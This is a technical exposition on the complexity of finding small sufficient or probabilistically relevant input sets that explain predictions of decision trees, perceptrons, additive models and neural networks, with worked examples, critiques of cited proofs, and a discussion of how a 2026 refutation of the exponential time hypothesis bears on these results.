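Kozachinskiy shows that decision trees have almost the same gap as networks when the inputs outside the set are filled in at random. For any constant ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish trees with d inputs that have a (1 − ε)-relevant set of at most d^ε inputs from those that have no ε-relevant set of fewer than d − d^ε inputs, unless SAT has a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm.

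A running time is quasi-polynomial if it is at most 2^((log n)^c) for some constant c. For example, n^(log n) grows faster than every polynomial but much more slowly than 2^n. Under this assumption, the theorem rules out the approximation factor d^(1−α) for every α > 0, every δ strictly between 0 and 1, and every margin γ < δ, because we can choose ε small enough for all three.

The proof for networks encodes a logical formula in the classifier and relies on the fact that it is hard to find an assignment that makes the formula true. Finding one is easy in a decision tree, because the path to any leaf with output 1 gives the required values. A polynomial-time translation of formulas into equivalent trees would therefore solve SAT in polynomial time.

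Some short formulas also have only enormous trees. Take

(a₁ OR b₁) AND (a₂ OR b₂) AND … AND (a₅₀ OR b₅₀).

There are 2^50 inputs in which exactly one member of each pair is 1. A path can end in output 1 only after it has found a 1 in every pair. The positions of those 1s distinguish each of these inputs from the others, so no two of them can share a leaf, and the tree has at least 2^50 leaves.

The padding step works for decision trees, because a tree can compute an AND of many inputs by testing them one after another. Kozachinskiy attaches such a chain of tests to every leaf with output 0. The remaining problem is to choose which inputs to fix at 1 so that the tree outputs 1 as often as possible. The number of fixed inputs does not matter here, because the padding turns a difference in probability into a difference in size.

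### One random clause at a time

A small decision tree cannot check every clause of a formula, but it can check one chosen at random. The probability that it outputs 1 is then an average over the clauses. This average is useful only if the formula comes from a problem in which it is hard even to tell whether all clauses can hold at once or only a limited share of them can.

Kozachinskiy uses the exact hitting set problem. Each clause lists k variables without negations, and an assignment satisfies the clause if exactly one of them is 1. For example, setting c to 1 and the other variables to 0 satisfies both {a, b, c} and {c, d, e}. Guruswami and Trevisan proved in 2005 that, for a suitable constant k, it is NP-hard to distinguish instances in which some assignment satisfies every clause from instances in which no assignment satisfies more than half of them.

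In the tree, a free input stands for a variable with value 1, and an input fixed at 1 stands for a variable with value 0. Satisfying a clause then means leaving exactly one of its inputs free. To reward this, the subtree for a clause tests the k inputs and one extra input z. It outputs 1 if exactly one of the k inputs is 0, or if all of them are 1 and z is 0. The probabilities are:

| Free inputs in the clause | Probability of output 1 if z is free | If z is fixed at 1 |
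|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 5/8 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 7/16 | 3/8 |
| 4 | 9/32 | 1/4 |

With z free, one free input gives the highest probability, and any other number of free inputs gives at most 5/8. The last column shows why z is necessary, since without it one free input would do no better than two.

The tree chooses a random clause by testing some further inputs, the selectors. Fixing selectors must also have a drawback, because otherwise S could limit the choice to a few clauses that are easy to satisfy together. Kozachinskiy therefore uses an odd number of selectors. If more of them are 0 than 1, the tree outputs 1 immediately. If more of them are 1, their values determine which clause the tree checks. When no selector is fixed, both cases have probability 1/2, but fixing a selector at 1 makes the immediate output of 1 less likely.

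For 1,000 clauses, 11 selectors are enough, because 1,024 of their 2,048 combinations contain more ones than zeros. If all clauses can hold, the best set reaches a probability of

1/2 + 1/2 · 3/4 = 7/8 = 0.875.

If at most half of the clauses can hold and S leaves all selectors free, at least 500 combinations lead to a clause whose probability is at most 5/8, so the total is at most 0.845. If S fixes a selector, the tree checks a clause at least 62 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, and the total is also below 0.845.

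### Repetition and the size of the tree

A gap between 0.845 and 0.875 is too small for the theorem, which needs one between ε and 1 − ε. Kozachinskiy widens it by combining many copies of the tree, each with its own inputs. The combined model outputs 1 if the share of copies that output 1 exceeds the midpoint between the two values. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share is very unlikely to fall on the wrong side of the midpoint if there are enough copies. For 1,000 clauses and 7,922 copies, the probability of output 1 is above 0.95 if all clauses can hold at once, and below 0.05 if at most half can.

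The number of copies grows with the inverse square of the gap, so it is constant only if the gap is constant. With m clauses, the tree needs about log₂ m selectors, and fixing one of many selectors changes the majority only slightly. The gap therefore shrinks like 1/√(log m), and the number of copies grows like log m.

This makes the tree large, because its branches never merge. Every leaf of the first copy has its own second copy below it, every leaf of each second copy has its own third, and so on. If one copy has ℓ leaves, K copies have about ℓ^K. Here ℓ is polynomial in m and K is proportional to log m, so the tree has up to m^(O(log m)) leaves, which is quasi-polynomial. The number of inputs remains polynomial.

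An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of this tree takes time quasi-polynomial in the size of the original formula. It would therefore solve SAT in quasi-polynomial time, but not necessarily in polynomial time, so Kozachinskiy has to assume more than P ≠ NP.

In two related cases, assuming P ≠ NP is enough to prove hardness of approximation. One is the free binary decision diagram, which works like a tree except that branches may merge. After each copy, the diagram only has to record how many copies have output 1 so far, so its size stays polynomial. Counting fill-ins is as easy for these diagrams as for trees, but no polynomial-time algorithm achieves the factor d^(1−α) unless P = NP. The other case is a tree with exact probabilities and δ = 7/8. A single copy with padding separates the two kinds of instance, because a set that falls even slightly short of 7/8 must make up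 the difference by fixing nearly all the padding inputs.

### Irreducible sets are hard too

For trees at δ = 1, the one-at-a-time deletion procedure finds an irreducible set in polynomial time. Izza and colleagues conjectured that finding one in polynomial time becomes impossible for lower thresholds. Arenas and colleagues prove the conjecture by showing that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds an irreducible δ-relevant set for every tree, input and δ.

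Their proof also uses a tree that checks a random clause. It starts from a formula whose clauses contain at most two literals, and values for some of its variables. The problem is to decide whether some of these variables can be set by coin tosses instead without lowering the expected number of satisfied clauses. Arenas and colleagues show that this is NP-hard by reducing the clique problem to it. In the corresponding tree, the probability of output 1 equals the expected number of satisfied clauses divided by the number of clauses.

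A formula with ten clauses illustrates the difficulty. It contains three copies each of (a OR NOT b) and (NOT a OR b), and two copies each of (NOT a) and (NOT b). With a = b = 1, six clauses hold. Freeing a variable means setting it to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Freeing either variable alone lowers the expected number of clauses that hold to 5.5, but freeing both raises it to 6.5. In a large formula, groups of variables that raise this number only when freed together can be as hard to find as cliques in a graph.

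The hardness result for irreducible sets treats δ as part of the input. Arenas and colleagues leave open whether these sets are also hard to find for a fixed threshold, such as δ = 0.9. They do prove that smallest sets are hard to find at every fixed threshold.

### Trees for which the search is easy

Arenas and colleagues show that a polynomial-time algorithm can find even a smallest δ-relevant set if the tree's split number is at most some constant. The split number is the largest number of inputs that any node's subtree shares with the rest of the tree.

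The simplest case is a tree that tests every input at only one node, so that the split number is 0. Let best(u, s) be the highest probability of reaching the original prediction from node u when at most s inputs below it are fixed. Suppose that u tests input i, and that its branches lead to u₀ and u₁. If i is free, both branches are equally likely, and the s fixed inputs have to be divided between them. If i is fixed, the path always follows the branch for the actual value xᵢ, and s − 1 inputs remain. Therefore

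best(u, s) = max( ½ · max over s₀ + s₁ = s of [best(u₀, s₀) + best(u₁, s₁)], best(u_(xᵢ), s − 1) ).

For s = 0, only the first option is available. The algorithm fills in a table from the leaves upwards, with one row per node and one column per size, then reads off the smallest s for which the root reaches δ. If subtrees share up to c inputs, the table needs a separate entry for each choice of which shared inputs to fix, which gives at most 2^c entries per node and size.

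Kozachinskiy's trees have a large split number because a variable usually appears in clauses on both sides of a selector test. Fixing the variable affects both sides, so the algorithm cannot treat them separately.

For monotone trees, the deletion procedure finds irreducible sets at every threshold. Finding a smallest sufficient set is still NP-hard when δ = 1, because the known proof for that case uses a monotone tree. The proof for lower thresholds uses trees that are not monotone, and Arenas and colleagues leave open whether the problem is also hard for monotone trees at those thresholds.

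For other trees, Arenas and colleagues translate the search into a formula and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that is often fast in practice but takes exponential time in the worst case. In the strict case, the formula has one variable for each input, which records whether the set contains it, and one for each node, which records whether some fill-in reaches it. Its clauses forbid fill-ins from reaching an opposing leaf. For a tree with |T| nodes and a set of at most k inputs, the formula's size is of the order dk + |T|. For thresholds below 1, the formula must also encode the addition of binary numbers, which increases its size to the order of d²|T| + dk. They tested these translations on synthetic data and on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images.

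### What the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis changes

The October 2026 algorithms for SAT do not affect Kozachinskiy's theorem. The exponential time hypothesis implies that SAT has no quasi-polynomial algorithm, and that statement implies P ≠ NP. Refuting the hypothesis removes one reason to believe the two weaker statements but does not contradict either of them.

The new running time is also far from quasi-polynomial. For a million variables, with natural logarithms and all hidden constants set to 1, the exponent n log log n / √(log n) is about 706,000. For a quasi-polynomial algorithm with exponent (log₂ n)³, it would be about 7,900.

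In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose replacing ETH with an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. Stearns and Hunt conjectured in 1990 that, for every constant ε above 0, no algorithm solves SAT on formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)). The new algorithms don't contradict this, because n / √(log n) grows faster than n^(1−ε) for every such ε. The hypothesis is much stronger than Kozachinskiy needs. Brunner and colleagues explain that even if it failed, SAT might still require time 2^(L^β) for some smaller constant β above 0, which would be enough to rule out quasi-polynomial algorithms.

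Papers published in the following weeks simplified the refutation but did not come close to quasi-polynomial time. Cook (2026) reports on an 18-page elementary proof by Mazor and Pass in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. On 28 November, Goenka and Jhanwar's *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT* (2026) still relied on the October bound of 2^(O(n/√(log n))) for formulas with O(n) clauses.

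The new methods also have limits. OpenAI's paper contains several versions of its algorithm, and *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) proves that one of them needs at least 2^(c√n) steps, for some constant c, on most random formulas with more than three clauses per variable. *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents a different algorithm. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) defines a class of related algorithms and proves that an important part of it cannot reach a running time of 2^(n^(1−c)) for any constant c above 0. These results concern particular methods, so an entirely different method could still be faster.

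The new algorithms change nothing at practical sizes. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), calculated that the version of OpenAI's algorithm in the main text tries every assignment on any formula with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. The faster version in an appendix does the same on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Dias and Lima find that, for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the running time guaranteed in the appendix stays above 2^n until the number of variables and clauses exceeds 2^(10^9).

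Anthropic's algorithm has lower thresholds, but they still exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 2^266. Majdoddin cites Szeider's figure of 2^275616 clauses for formulas with five clauses per variable. With improvements of his own, he estimates that the algorithm would overtake the best earlier methods at about 2^420 clauses for formulas with as many clauses as variables.

Faster algorithms for SAT also don't automatically speed up the search for relevant sets. Fortnow notes on the blog Computational Complexity that faster SAT algorithms give nothing new for problems such as Subset Sum, because translating these problems into SAT creates too many variables. The translation for trees has the same problem. Its formula can have about d²|T| variables, so even the new algorithm would take longer than testing all 2^d sets directly.

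The refutation does affect estimates of how much time an approximation needs when polynomial time is not enough. For networks with a probability margin, testing every set of up to d^α inputs achieves the factor d^(1−α) with about 2^(d^α · log₂ d) tests. Brunner and colleagues proved that if a polynomial-time reduction turns formulas of size s into instances with about s^b inputs, the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out algorithms that solve those instances in time 2^(d^(1/b−ε)). The reduction for networks produces about n^(1/α) inputs from n variables, apart from logarithmic factors, so b = 1/α. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm achieves the factor d^(1−α) in time 2^(d^(α−ε)), so testing all sets of up to d^α inputs is close to optimal. Ruling out randomised algorithms requires the randomised version of the hypothesis.

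### A single perceptron: sort the weights

A perceptron, or linear classifier, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. Barceló and colleagues showed in a 2020 comparison of models that sorting finds a smallest sufficient set for a perceptron.

Take the weights 5, 3, 2 and 1 and the threshold 6. On the input of all ones, the sum is 11 and the output is 1. In the worst case every free input becomes 0, so a set is sufficient exactly when its weights add up to at least 6. The largest weight is not enough alone, but the two largest add up to 8. The first two inputs therefore form a smallest sufficient set. (The sets with weights 5 and 2, and 5 and 1, are equally small.)

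Negative weights require only a small change. For an output of 1, an input supports the prediction if it is 1 and has a positive weight, or if it is 0 and has a negative weight. Fixing a supporting input raises the worst-case sum by the absolute value of its weight, while fixing any other input doesn't raise it. The algorithm adds the supporting inputs in descending order of this gain until the worst-case sum reaches the threshold. No other set of the same size can have a larger total gain, so the approximation factor is 1. If the output is 0, the same method works with the signs reversed.

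### Linear models with random fill-in

The same order is best when fill-ins are random. Suppose two supporting inputs have gains a and b, with a at least as large as b, and we may fix only one of them. If the coin toss for the free input favours the prediction, both choices give the same sum. If it goes against the prediction, fixing the input with gain a gives the larger sum. So for every size k, fixing the k supporting inputs with the largest gains keeps the prediction with the highest probability. An algorithm therefore has to consider at most d + 1 sets instead of 2^d.

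In the example with weights 5, 3, 2 and 1, fixing no inputs keeps the prediction on 8 of 16 fill-ins, and fixing only the first input keeps it on 7 of 8. One input is therefore enough at δ = 0.85, while a strict guarantee requires two.

The remaining step is to compute the probability for each of these sets. This is hard to do exactly when the weights are large, because it requires counting how many combinations of the free weights reach a given total. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem, known as counting knapsack solutions, would imply P = NP. An algorithm that found exact smallest sets for every δ would also solve the counting problem, because one could vary δ to find the exact point at which one input stops being enough. The exact problem with δ as part of the input is therefore intractable even for a single perceptron. If the weights are small integers, however, a table of all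 possible sums gives the exact counts quickly. For 1,000 inputs with weights up to 100, such a table has about 100,000 columns.

A probability margin removes the difficulty for all weights. Fixing another supporting input never lowers the probability, so an algorithm can use binary search to find where the sorted sets begin to pass the sampling test. For 1,000 inputs and γ = 0.05, ten tests of 2,721 draws each give a correct answer at least two thirds of the time, and more draws quickly make errors rare. The resulting size is correct under the definition with a margin, so the approximation factor is again 1. For networks, approximation within a factor of d^(1−α) remains hard even with the same margin.

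Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) use a slightly different tolerance in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*. Their algorithm may replace δ with a threshold δ* between δ − ε and δ + ε, but it must then return a smallest set for δ*. They prove that this can be done efficiently for linear models. The tolerance helps because it allows δ* to be chosen at random. Only d + 1 probabilities matter, so a random δ* is unlikely to lie extremely close to any of them. A polynomial number of samples is then enough to tell whether each probability is above or below δ*, and the first set whose probability is above δ* is a smallest one.

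### Additive models

An additive model replaces each weighted input with a function of that input. It outputs 1 if

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

reaches a threshold. When every input is 0 or 1, this is just a linear model, because any function of a single bit has the form w · x + c. The results for perceptrons then apply without change. New questions arise when inputs can take more than two values.

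Sorting still works for strict guarantees. In the worst case, each free input takes the value that minimizes its function, so the gain from fixing input i is fᵢ(xᵢ) minus the minimum of fᵢ. Once we know these minima, we can find a smallest sufficient set by fixing inputs in order of decreasing gain until the set is sufficient.

The strict problem is therefore as hard as minimising each function. Step functions and short tables are easy to minimise. In a neural additive model, every fᵢ is a small neural network with one input. If the network has a single hidden layer of h ReLU neurons, its graph consists of at most h + 1 straight pieces, and its minimum over an interval lies either where two pieces meet or at an end of the interval. But for deep networks, the results by Bournez and colleagues on narrow networks show that the smallest output can be NP-hard to approximate even with one real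 input and four neurons per layer.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) turns the sorting idea into a practical method. It first computes bounds for each small network separately, a step that can run in parallel. It then finds a smallest sufficient set using a number of verifier calls that grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs. For a general network, the deletion procedure needs one call per input just to find an irreducible set. *Additive Models Explained* (2025), a broader study of the complexity of explaining additive models, finds that the difficulty depends strongly on which values the inputs can take, so writing a neural network in additive form makes some kinds of explanation easier only for certain input domains.

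With random fill-in, a single order no longer works for every additive model. Suppose two inputs have four equally likely values each. The first contributes 0, 3, 3 or 3 to the sum, the second contributes 2, 2, 2 or 3, and both actually contribute 3. We may fix only one of them:

| Threshold | Probability with the first input fixed | With the second input fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 6 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

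Fixing the first input is better at threshold 5, because it rules out that input's rare but large drop to 0, while fixing the second is better at threshold 6, because that input usually falls just short. Sampling can still estimate the probability for any given set, but the sorting argument no longer reduces the choice to d + 1 sets.

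## Guarantees averaged over many inputs

The main theorem is about algorithms that must succeed on every network and every input, including the rare all-ones inputs constructed in its proof. An algorithm that only has to succeed on average over inputs can fail on these rare cases. This sometimes makes small sets much easier to find, but the result then depends heavily on which inputs the average covers.

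### One set for the whole model

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues look for a single set of inputs that explains a model as a whole. To score a set S, draw an input x at random, and then draw a second input z from the same distribution among those that agree with x on S. The score is the probability that the model makes the same prediction for both:

v(S) = E_x [ P_z( Φ(z) = Φ(x) | z_S = x_S ) ].

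S is relevant for the whole model if v(S) ≥ δ. The same positions are fixed for every x, but their values come from x.

Take the classifier a OR NOT b with coin-toss inputs. The table gives the probability of keeping each prediction:

| Input (a, b) | Prediction | None fixed | a fixed | b fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
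| (0, 0) | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Average v(S) | | 5/8 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 |

Fixing b makes the prediction for (1, 1) less stable, and this non-monotonicity is what complicates the search when explaining a single prediction. But fixing b also makes the other three predictions more stable, and the average stability rises.

Even if a set scores 0.99 on average, up to 10 percent of inputs may keep their prediction with a probability of only 0.9 or less. A set for the whole model can also be far larger than the sets for its individual predictions. Suppose a classifier has 10 address bits and 1,024 data bits, and outputs the data bit at the given address. For any single prediction, the address and the selected bit form a sufficient set of 11 bits. For the whole model at δ = 0.9, the smallest set has 830 bits. It must include all the address bits, because leaving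 one free limits the score to 0.75, and it must also include 820 of the data bits.

### Why the score never falls

Let g be the probability of output 1 once the values on S are fixed. Given those values, x and z are independent draws, so their predictions agree with probability g² + (1 − g)². Now add an input t, which is 1 with probability p given the fixed values. Let g₁ and g₀ be the probabilities of output 1 when t is 1 and when t is 0. Then g = p·g₁ + (1 − p)·g₀, and substituting this into the score gives the gain:

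v(S ∪ {t}) − v(S) = E[ 2p(1 − p)(g₁ − g₀)² ].

A square cannot be negative, so adding an input never lowers the score. Bassan and colleagues prove this for every distribution, including those with correlated inputs, and extend the proof to several output classes and continuous inputs.

If the inputs are independent, the score is also supermodular, which means that the gain from adding an input never shrinks as the set grows. To see why, take another input i that is 1 with probability q, and write g₁₁, g₁₀, g₀₁ and g₀₀ for the probabilities of output 1 given the values of i and t. Adding t after i gains more than adding t before i, by

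E[ 2p(1 − p) · q(1 − q) · (g₁₁ − g₁₀ − g₀₁ + g₀₀)² ].

The bracket measures how strongly the two inputs interact. For a OR NOT b it equals 1, so the expression is 1/8. This matches the table, where the first input gains 1/8 and the second gains 1/4.

Correlation between inputs can break supermodularity. In an example from Bassan and colleagues, the model outputs x₁, and x₂ agrees with x₁ 70 percent of the time. Adding x₂ to the empty set raises the score from 0.52 to 0.60, but adding it after x₁ does not raise the score.

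### Deleting inputs one at a time

Because the score is monotone, deleting inputs one at a time finds an irreducible set at every threshold. At each step, Bassan and colleagues remove the input whose removal leaves the highest score, as long as that score is at least δ. The paper's appendix describes this rule correctly, but the pseudocode checks the lowest remaining score instead of the highest, so it stops as soon as a single input is indispensable. For a model that outputs x₁ and ignores 99 other inputs, the pseudocode would return all 100.

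The procedure is fast whenever the score is easy to compute. For a decision tree with independent inputs, one can compute the score by adding up the contributions of all pairs of leaves. For any model, one can use a dataset as the distribution and compare all pairs of data points. Irreducible sets for a whole tree are therefore easy to find, although finding them for single predictions is NP-hard.

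When a network's input bits are set by coin tosses, computing the exact score is still intractable, because the empty set scores 1 exactly when the network is constant, and deciding whether a network is constant is as hard as SAT. Sampling pairs of inputs gives a good estimate of the score, but Bassan and colleagues do not establish how large the estimation error can be before the guarantee of irreducibility fails.

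There may also be a huge number of irreducible sets. At δ = 1 there is only one, but Bassan and colleagues count about 2^d/√d for a majority vote among d inputs at a suitable lower δ. With 101 inputs, that is about 2 × 10^29 sets, each with 51 members.

### Adding inputs one at a time

To approximate the smallest set, Bassan and colleagues use the opposite procedure, which starts with the empty set and repeatedly adds the input that raises the score most. The printed pseudocode also stops too early, just before adding the input that would bring the score up to δ. For a OR NOT b at δ = 0.7, it would return the empty set, which scores only 5/8. The loop should continue while v(S) < δ and choose among inputs outside S. The survey *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes this standard rule for such problems.

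The approximation factor depends on the curvature κ, which measures how much more an input can gain when added last than when added first:

κ = 1 − min over i of [ v({i}) − v(∅) ] / [ v(all) − v(all except i) ].

The minimum covers only inputs that affect the score. The paper prints this fraction upside down, which would make κ zero or negative for every supermodular score. *Submodular Maximization under Supermodular Constraint* (2026), which defines a similar curvature for cost functions, puts the smaller quantity in the numerator, as above.

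With this correction, Bassan and colleagues' factor is of the order of

1/(1 − κ) + ln( v(all) / min over i of v({i}) ).

If there are two output classes, every score is at least 1/2, so the logarithm is at most 0.69 and the bound depends mainly on the curvature term. For a monotone supermodular score, a short argument gives a bound without the logarithm. If the smallest set has k* members, the procedure returns a set with at most k*/(1 − κ) members, rounded up.

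To prove this, let O be a smallest set, and let S be the procedure's set at any point before it reaches δ. The members that S and O share have gains at least as large in S as in O, because the procedure added them to larger sets. Since O reaches δ and S doesn't, the other members of S have a smaller total gain than the members of O missing from S. But each of those other members had at least as large a gain as any missing member would have if added first, because the procedure chose it over the missing members. A missing member's gain within O is at most 1/(1 − κ) times its gain when added first. The number of other members of S is therefore less than 1/(1 − κ) times the number of missing members of O, so S has fewer than k*/(1 − κ) members. The next addition brings it to at most that number, rounded up.

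The factor is useful when inputs contribute mostly on their own. For a OR NOT b, κ is 1/2 and the factor is 2. If no input gains more than three times as much when added last as when added first, the factor is at most 3. But for an AND of ten coin-toss inputs, the first input gains 2^(−19) and the last gains 2^(−10), so the guaranteed factor is 512, far worse than the factor of 10 from returning all inputs. (The procedure actually does well here, since all ten inputs are interchangeable.)

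For a XOR b, neither input gains anything alone, so κ = 1 and there is no guarantee. The classifier

(a = b) OR (v₁ AND v₂ AND … AND v₁₈)

shows that the procedure can really fail in this situation. As in the greedy search for a single prediction, a and b help only together. With coin-toss inputs they score above 0.99999, but at δ = 0.9 the procedure adds all 18 of the vᵢ first and ends up with all 20 inputs, ten times as many as necessary.

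Bassan and colleagues try to exclude infinite factors by first removing redundant inputs, which never affect the prediction. They then assume that adding any one of the remaining inputs first produces a gain, but XOR is a counterexample. Where this gain is positive, they bound it from below by 1/|D|² for a dataset D and call the resulting factor constant because the dataset is fixed. With 1,000 data points, this bound still allows a factor of one million.

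The same weakness appears when the number of inputs is fixed and the goal is the highest score. *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (2017) shows that for supermodular functions, the greedy procedure's score is at least the best possible score times the submodularity ratio. This ratio compares how much inputs raise the score when added separately with how much they raise it when added together. For XOR the ratio is 0, so the bound is trivial.

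### Datasets rarely have independent features

The theorem with the curvature term assumes that the distribution comes from a dataset and that its features are independent. These assumptions are rarely both true. If m features vary independently, every combination of their values has positive probability and so must occur in the dataset, which requires at least 2^m data points. A dataset with a million points can therefore have at most 19 independent features that vary.

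With so few features, an algorithm can find the smallest set exactly. Features that never vary don't affect the score, and the others have at most |D| subsets. The algorithm can score every subset by comparing all pairs of data points, which takes time roughly proportional to |D|³. An approximation factor of 1 is therefore achievable where the theorem's assumptions hold literally.

Scoring by dataset also fails for features with many distinct values. If 1,000 loan applicants all have different incomes, each income matches only one applicant, so the set containing only income scores 1 whatever the model does.

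A more useful compromise takes each feature's frequencies from the data but draws the features independently. The score is then supermodular for any number of features. It is easy to compute exactly for trees, but for networks one has to estimate it by sampling.

### What the proof for single predictions shows

Bassan and colleagues contrast their results for whole models with a claim about single predictions. They say that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves any bounded approximation factor for neural networks, even if the dataset contains only one point. Taken literally, this is false. With one data point, running the network once shows whether the empty set is enough. If it isn't, the smallest set contains at least one input, so the set of all d inputs is at most d times as large.

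The proof in the appendix starts from a formula F with n variables that is false when all of them are 1. The network computes

F(x₁, …, xₙ) OR (x₁ AND x₂ AND … AND xₙ),

the input to be explained is all ones, and the only data point is all zeros. Every free input therefore becomes 0. A set smaller than the whole input keeps the prediction exactly when setting its members to 1 and the other variables to 0 satisfies F. So the whole input is the only relevant set if and only if F is unsatisfiable.

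This proves that it is NP-hard to find an irreducible or a smallest set. According to the appendix, an approximation algorithm would also decide whether any relevant set exists, but one always does, because the whole input is relevant. The smallest set might have n members for an unsatisfiable formula and n − 1 for a satisfiable one, so the construction only rules out approximation factors below n/(n − 1). If the large AND has its own padding inputs, the construction rules out the factor d^(1−α), as with baseline sufficiency, and the contrast can rely on this stronger bound.

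The paper makes the same claim about contrastive sets, which are sets of inputs that alter the prediction when changed. The argument works in this case because a contrastive set may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard.

Another problem with the comparison is that it fills in the free inputs differently for the two problems. The score for the whole model compares data points that already agree on S, while the proof for single predictions builds a new input from values of x and of the data point. Applying either rule to both problems removes most of the contrast between them.

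Suppose we explain a single prediction at δ = 1 by comparing x with existing data points. A set of inputs is then sufficient if every data point with a different prediction differs from x on at least one input in the set. Finding the smallest such set is the hitting set problem again, so a greedy algorithm finds a sufficient set at most 1 + ln W times as large as the smallest one, where W is the number of data points with a different prediction.

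Now suppose we explain a whole model by combining values from pairs of data points. Two data points, all zeros and all ones, are enough to make this hard. Take the classifier

t AND ( F(a₁, …, aₙ) OR (v₁ AND v₂ AND … AND vₘ) ).

If we draw x and z from these two points, half of the pairs repeat the same point, so they always keep the prediction. For any δ above 3/4, a relevant set must keep the prediction for the other pairs too. When x is all ones, the set must contain t and either the variables set to 1 in a satisfying assignment of F or all the padding inputs. When x is all zeros, fixing t at 0 is enough. The smallest set therefore has at most n + 1 members if F is satisfiable and at least m + 1 if it isn't. With enough padding inputs, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the size of the smallest set for this averaged guarantee within a factor of d^(1−α) unless P = NP.

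Averaging alone therefore doesn't make the problem easier. Bassan and colleagues' results also require x and the fill-ins to follow the same distribution, since otherwise the gain is no longer a sum of squares.

### Small sets for most inputs

Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, give an algorithm that returns a separate set for each input. The inputs are uniformly random bit strings. Each set is (1 − ε)-relevant, except on a small share β of inputs, where the algorithm may fail.

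The guarantee bounds the size of the set in terms of the average certificate complexity C(f), which is the size of the smallest sufficient set for an input, averaged over all inputs. For the classifier with 10 address bits and 1,024 data bits, C(f) is 11. The algorithm finds sets whose size is polynomial in C(f), 1/ε and 1/β and does not depend on d, the number of input variables. Its running time is polynomial in C(f), 1/ε, 1/β and d.

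The algorithm chooses inputs by noise sensitivity, which is the probability that the prediction changes if each input bit is redrawn with some small probability p. It works as follows:

1. For each input, estimate by sampling how much fixing it would reduce the noise sensitivity, averaged over its two values.
2. Add the input with the largest reduction to the set and fix it at its value in x.
3. Repeat with the restricted classifier until the set has k members.
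4. Check by sampling whether the set is (1 − ε)-relevant.

XOR shows why this criterion helps. Suppose a classifier with d inputs computes a XOR b. Fixing any one input leaves the probability of keeping the prediction at 1/2, so a greedy search for the highest probability can't distinguish a and b from the other inputs. Blanc and colleagues point out that the anchors method may therefore add all d − 2 irrelevant inputs. But at p = 0.1, the noise sensitivity is 0.095. Fixing a or b reduces it to 0.05, and fixing any other input doesn't change it, so the algorithm picks a and b first.

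The choice at each step depends only on the values fixed so far. All runs of the algorithm therefore follow paths in one decision tree T, which the algorithm never builds in full. If T has depth 50, it can have 2^50 leaves, but explaining one prediction takes only 50 choices.

If a decision tree T agrees with the classifier on almost all inputs, then for almost every input x, the variables tested on x's path through T form a relevant set. Any input z that agrees with x on these variables reaches the same leaf, so T gives both the same output. The classifier can therefore give x and z different predictions only if it disagrees with T on at least one of them. If T and the classifier disagree on at most a share εβ/2 of all inputs, then by Markov's inequality the variables on the path fail to be (1 − ε)-relevant for at most a share β of inputs. For ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the tree may disagree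 with the classifier on up to 0.25 percent of inputs.

Such a tree exists because a theorem that Smyth proved in 2002 implies that, if C(f) is small, some decision tree of depth O(C(f)²/η⁹) disagrees with the classifier on at most a fraction η of inputs. An earlier result on learning trees shows that choosing inputs by noise sensitivity gives a tree that is almost as accurate, though deeper.

Combining these bounds gives sets whose size grows like C(f)⁶/(εβ)³⁰. For C(f) = 2 and ε = β = 0.1, with hidden constants set to 1, this is about 6 × 10^61 inputs. Guaranteed sizes this large are not useful for real models, but the theorem is still valuable because the bound does not depend on d.

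### Why this does not contradict the worst-case theorem

Blanc and colleagues write that their result is compatible with the theorem by Wäldchen and colleagues because the algorithm may fail on some inputs and because it doesn't have to come close to the smallest set for any particular input.

In the 918-input example from the proof of the main theorem, an algorithm that is allowed to fail on a few inputs can find small sufficient sets without deciding whether the formula is satisfiable. For the unsatisfiable formula, the classifier outputs 1 only if all 903 padding inputs are 1, which happens with probability 2^(−903). For almost every random input, a single padding input with value 0 is therefore a sufficient set. For the satisfiable formula with three clauses, three inputs with value 0 are enough about 94 percent of the time: a copy of a, a copy of b, and a padding input. The algorithm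 can thus find small sets for nearly all inputs in both cases. Deciding whether the formula is satisfiable would require a good answer for the all-ones input, which is one of the inputs where the algorithm is allowed to fail.

The comparison with an average also weakens the guarantee for inputs that have unusually small sufficient sets. For example, suppose a classifier outputs 1 if s = 1 and otherwise outputs the XOR of d − 1 other input bits. Half of all inputs have s = 1, and for these s alone is sufficient. For the other half, a sufficient set needs at least d − 1 bits. C(f) is therefore about d/2, and the bound on the size of the returned set exceeds d even for inputs where s alone is sufficient.

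### Guarantees for every input of a monotone function

Later work removes the exceptions for monotone functions, whose output never falls when an input rises. For these functions, a single evaluation shows whether a set is sufficient. If the original output is 1, the test is to set all free inputs to 0, which is the worst case.

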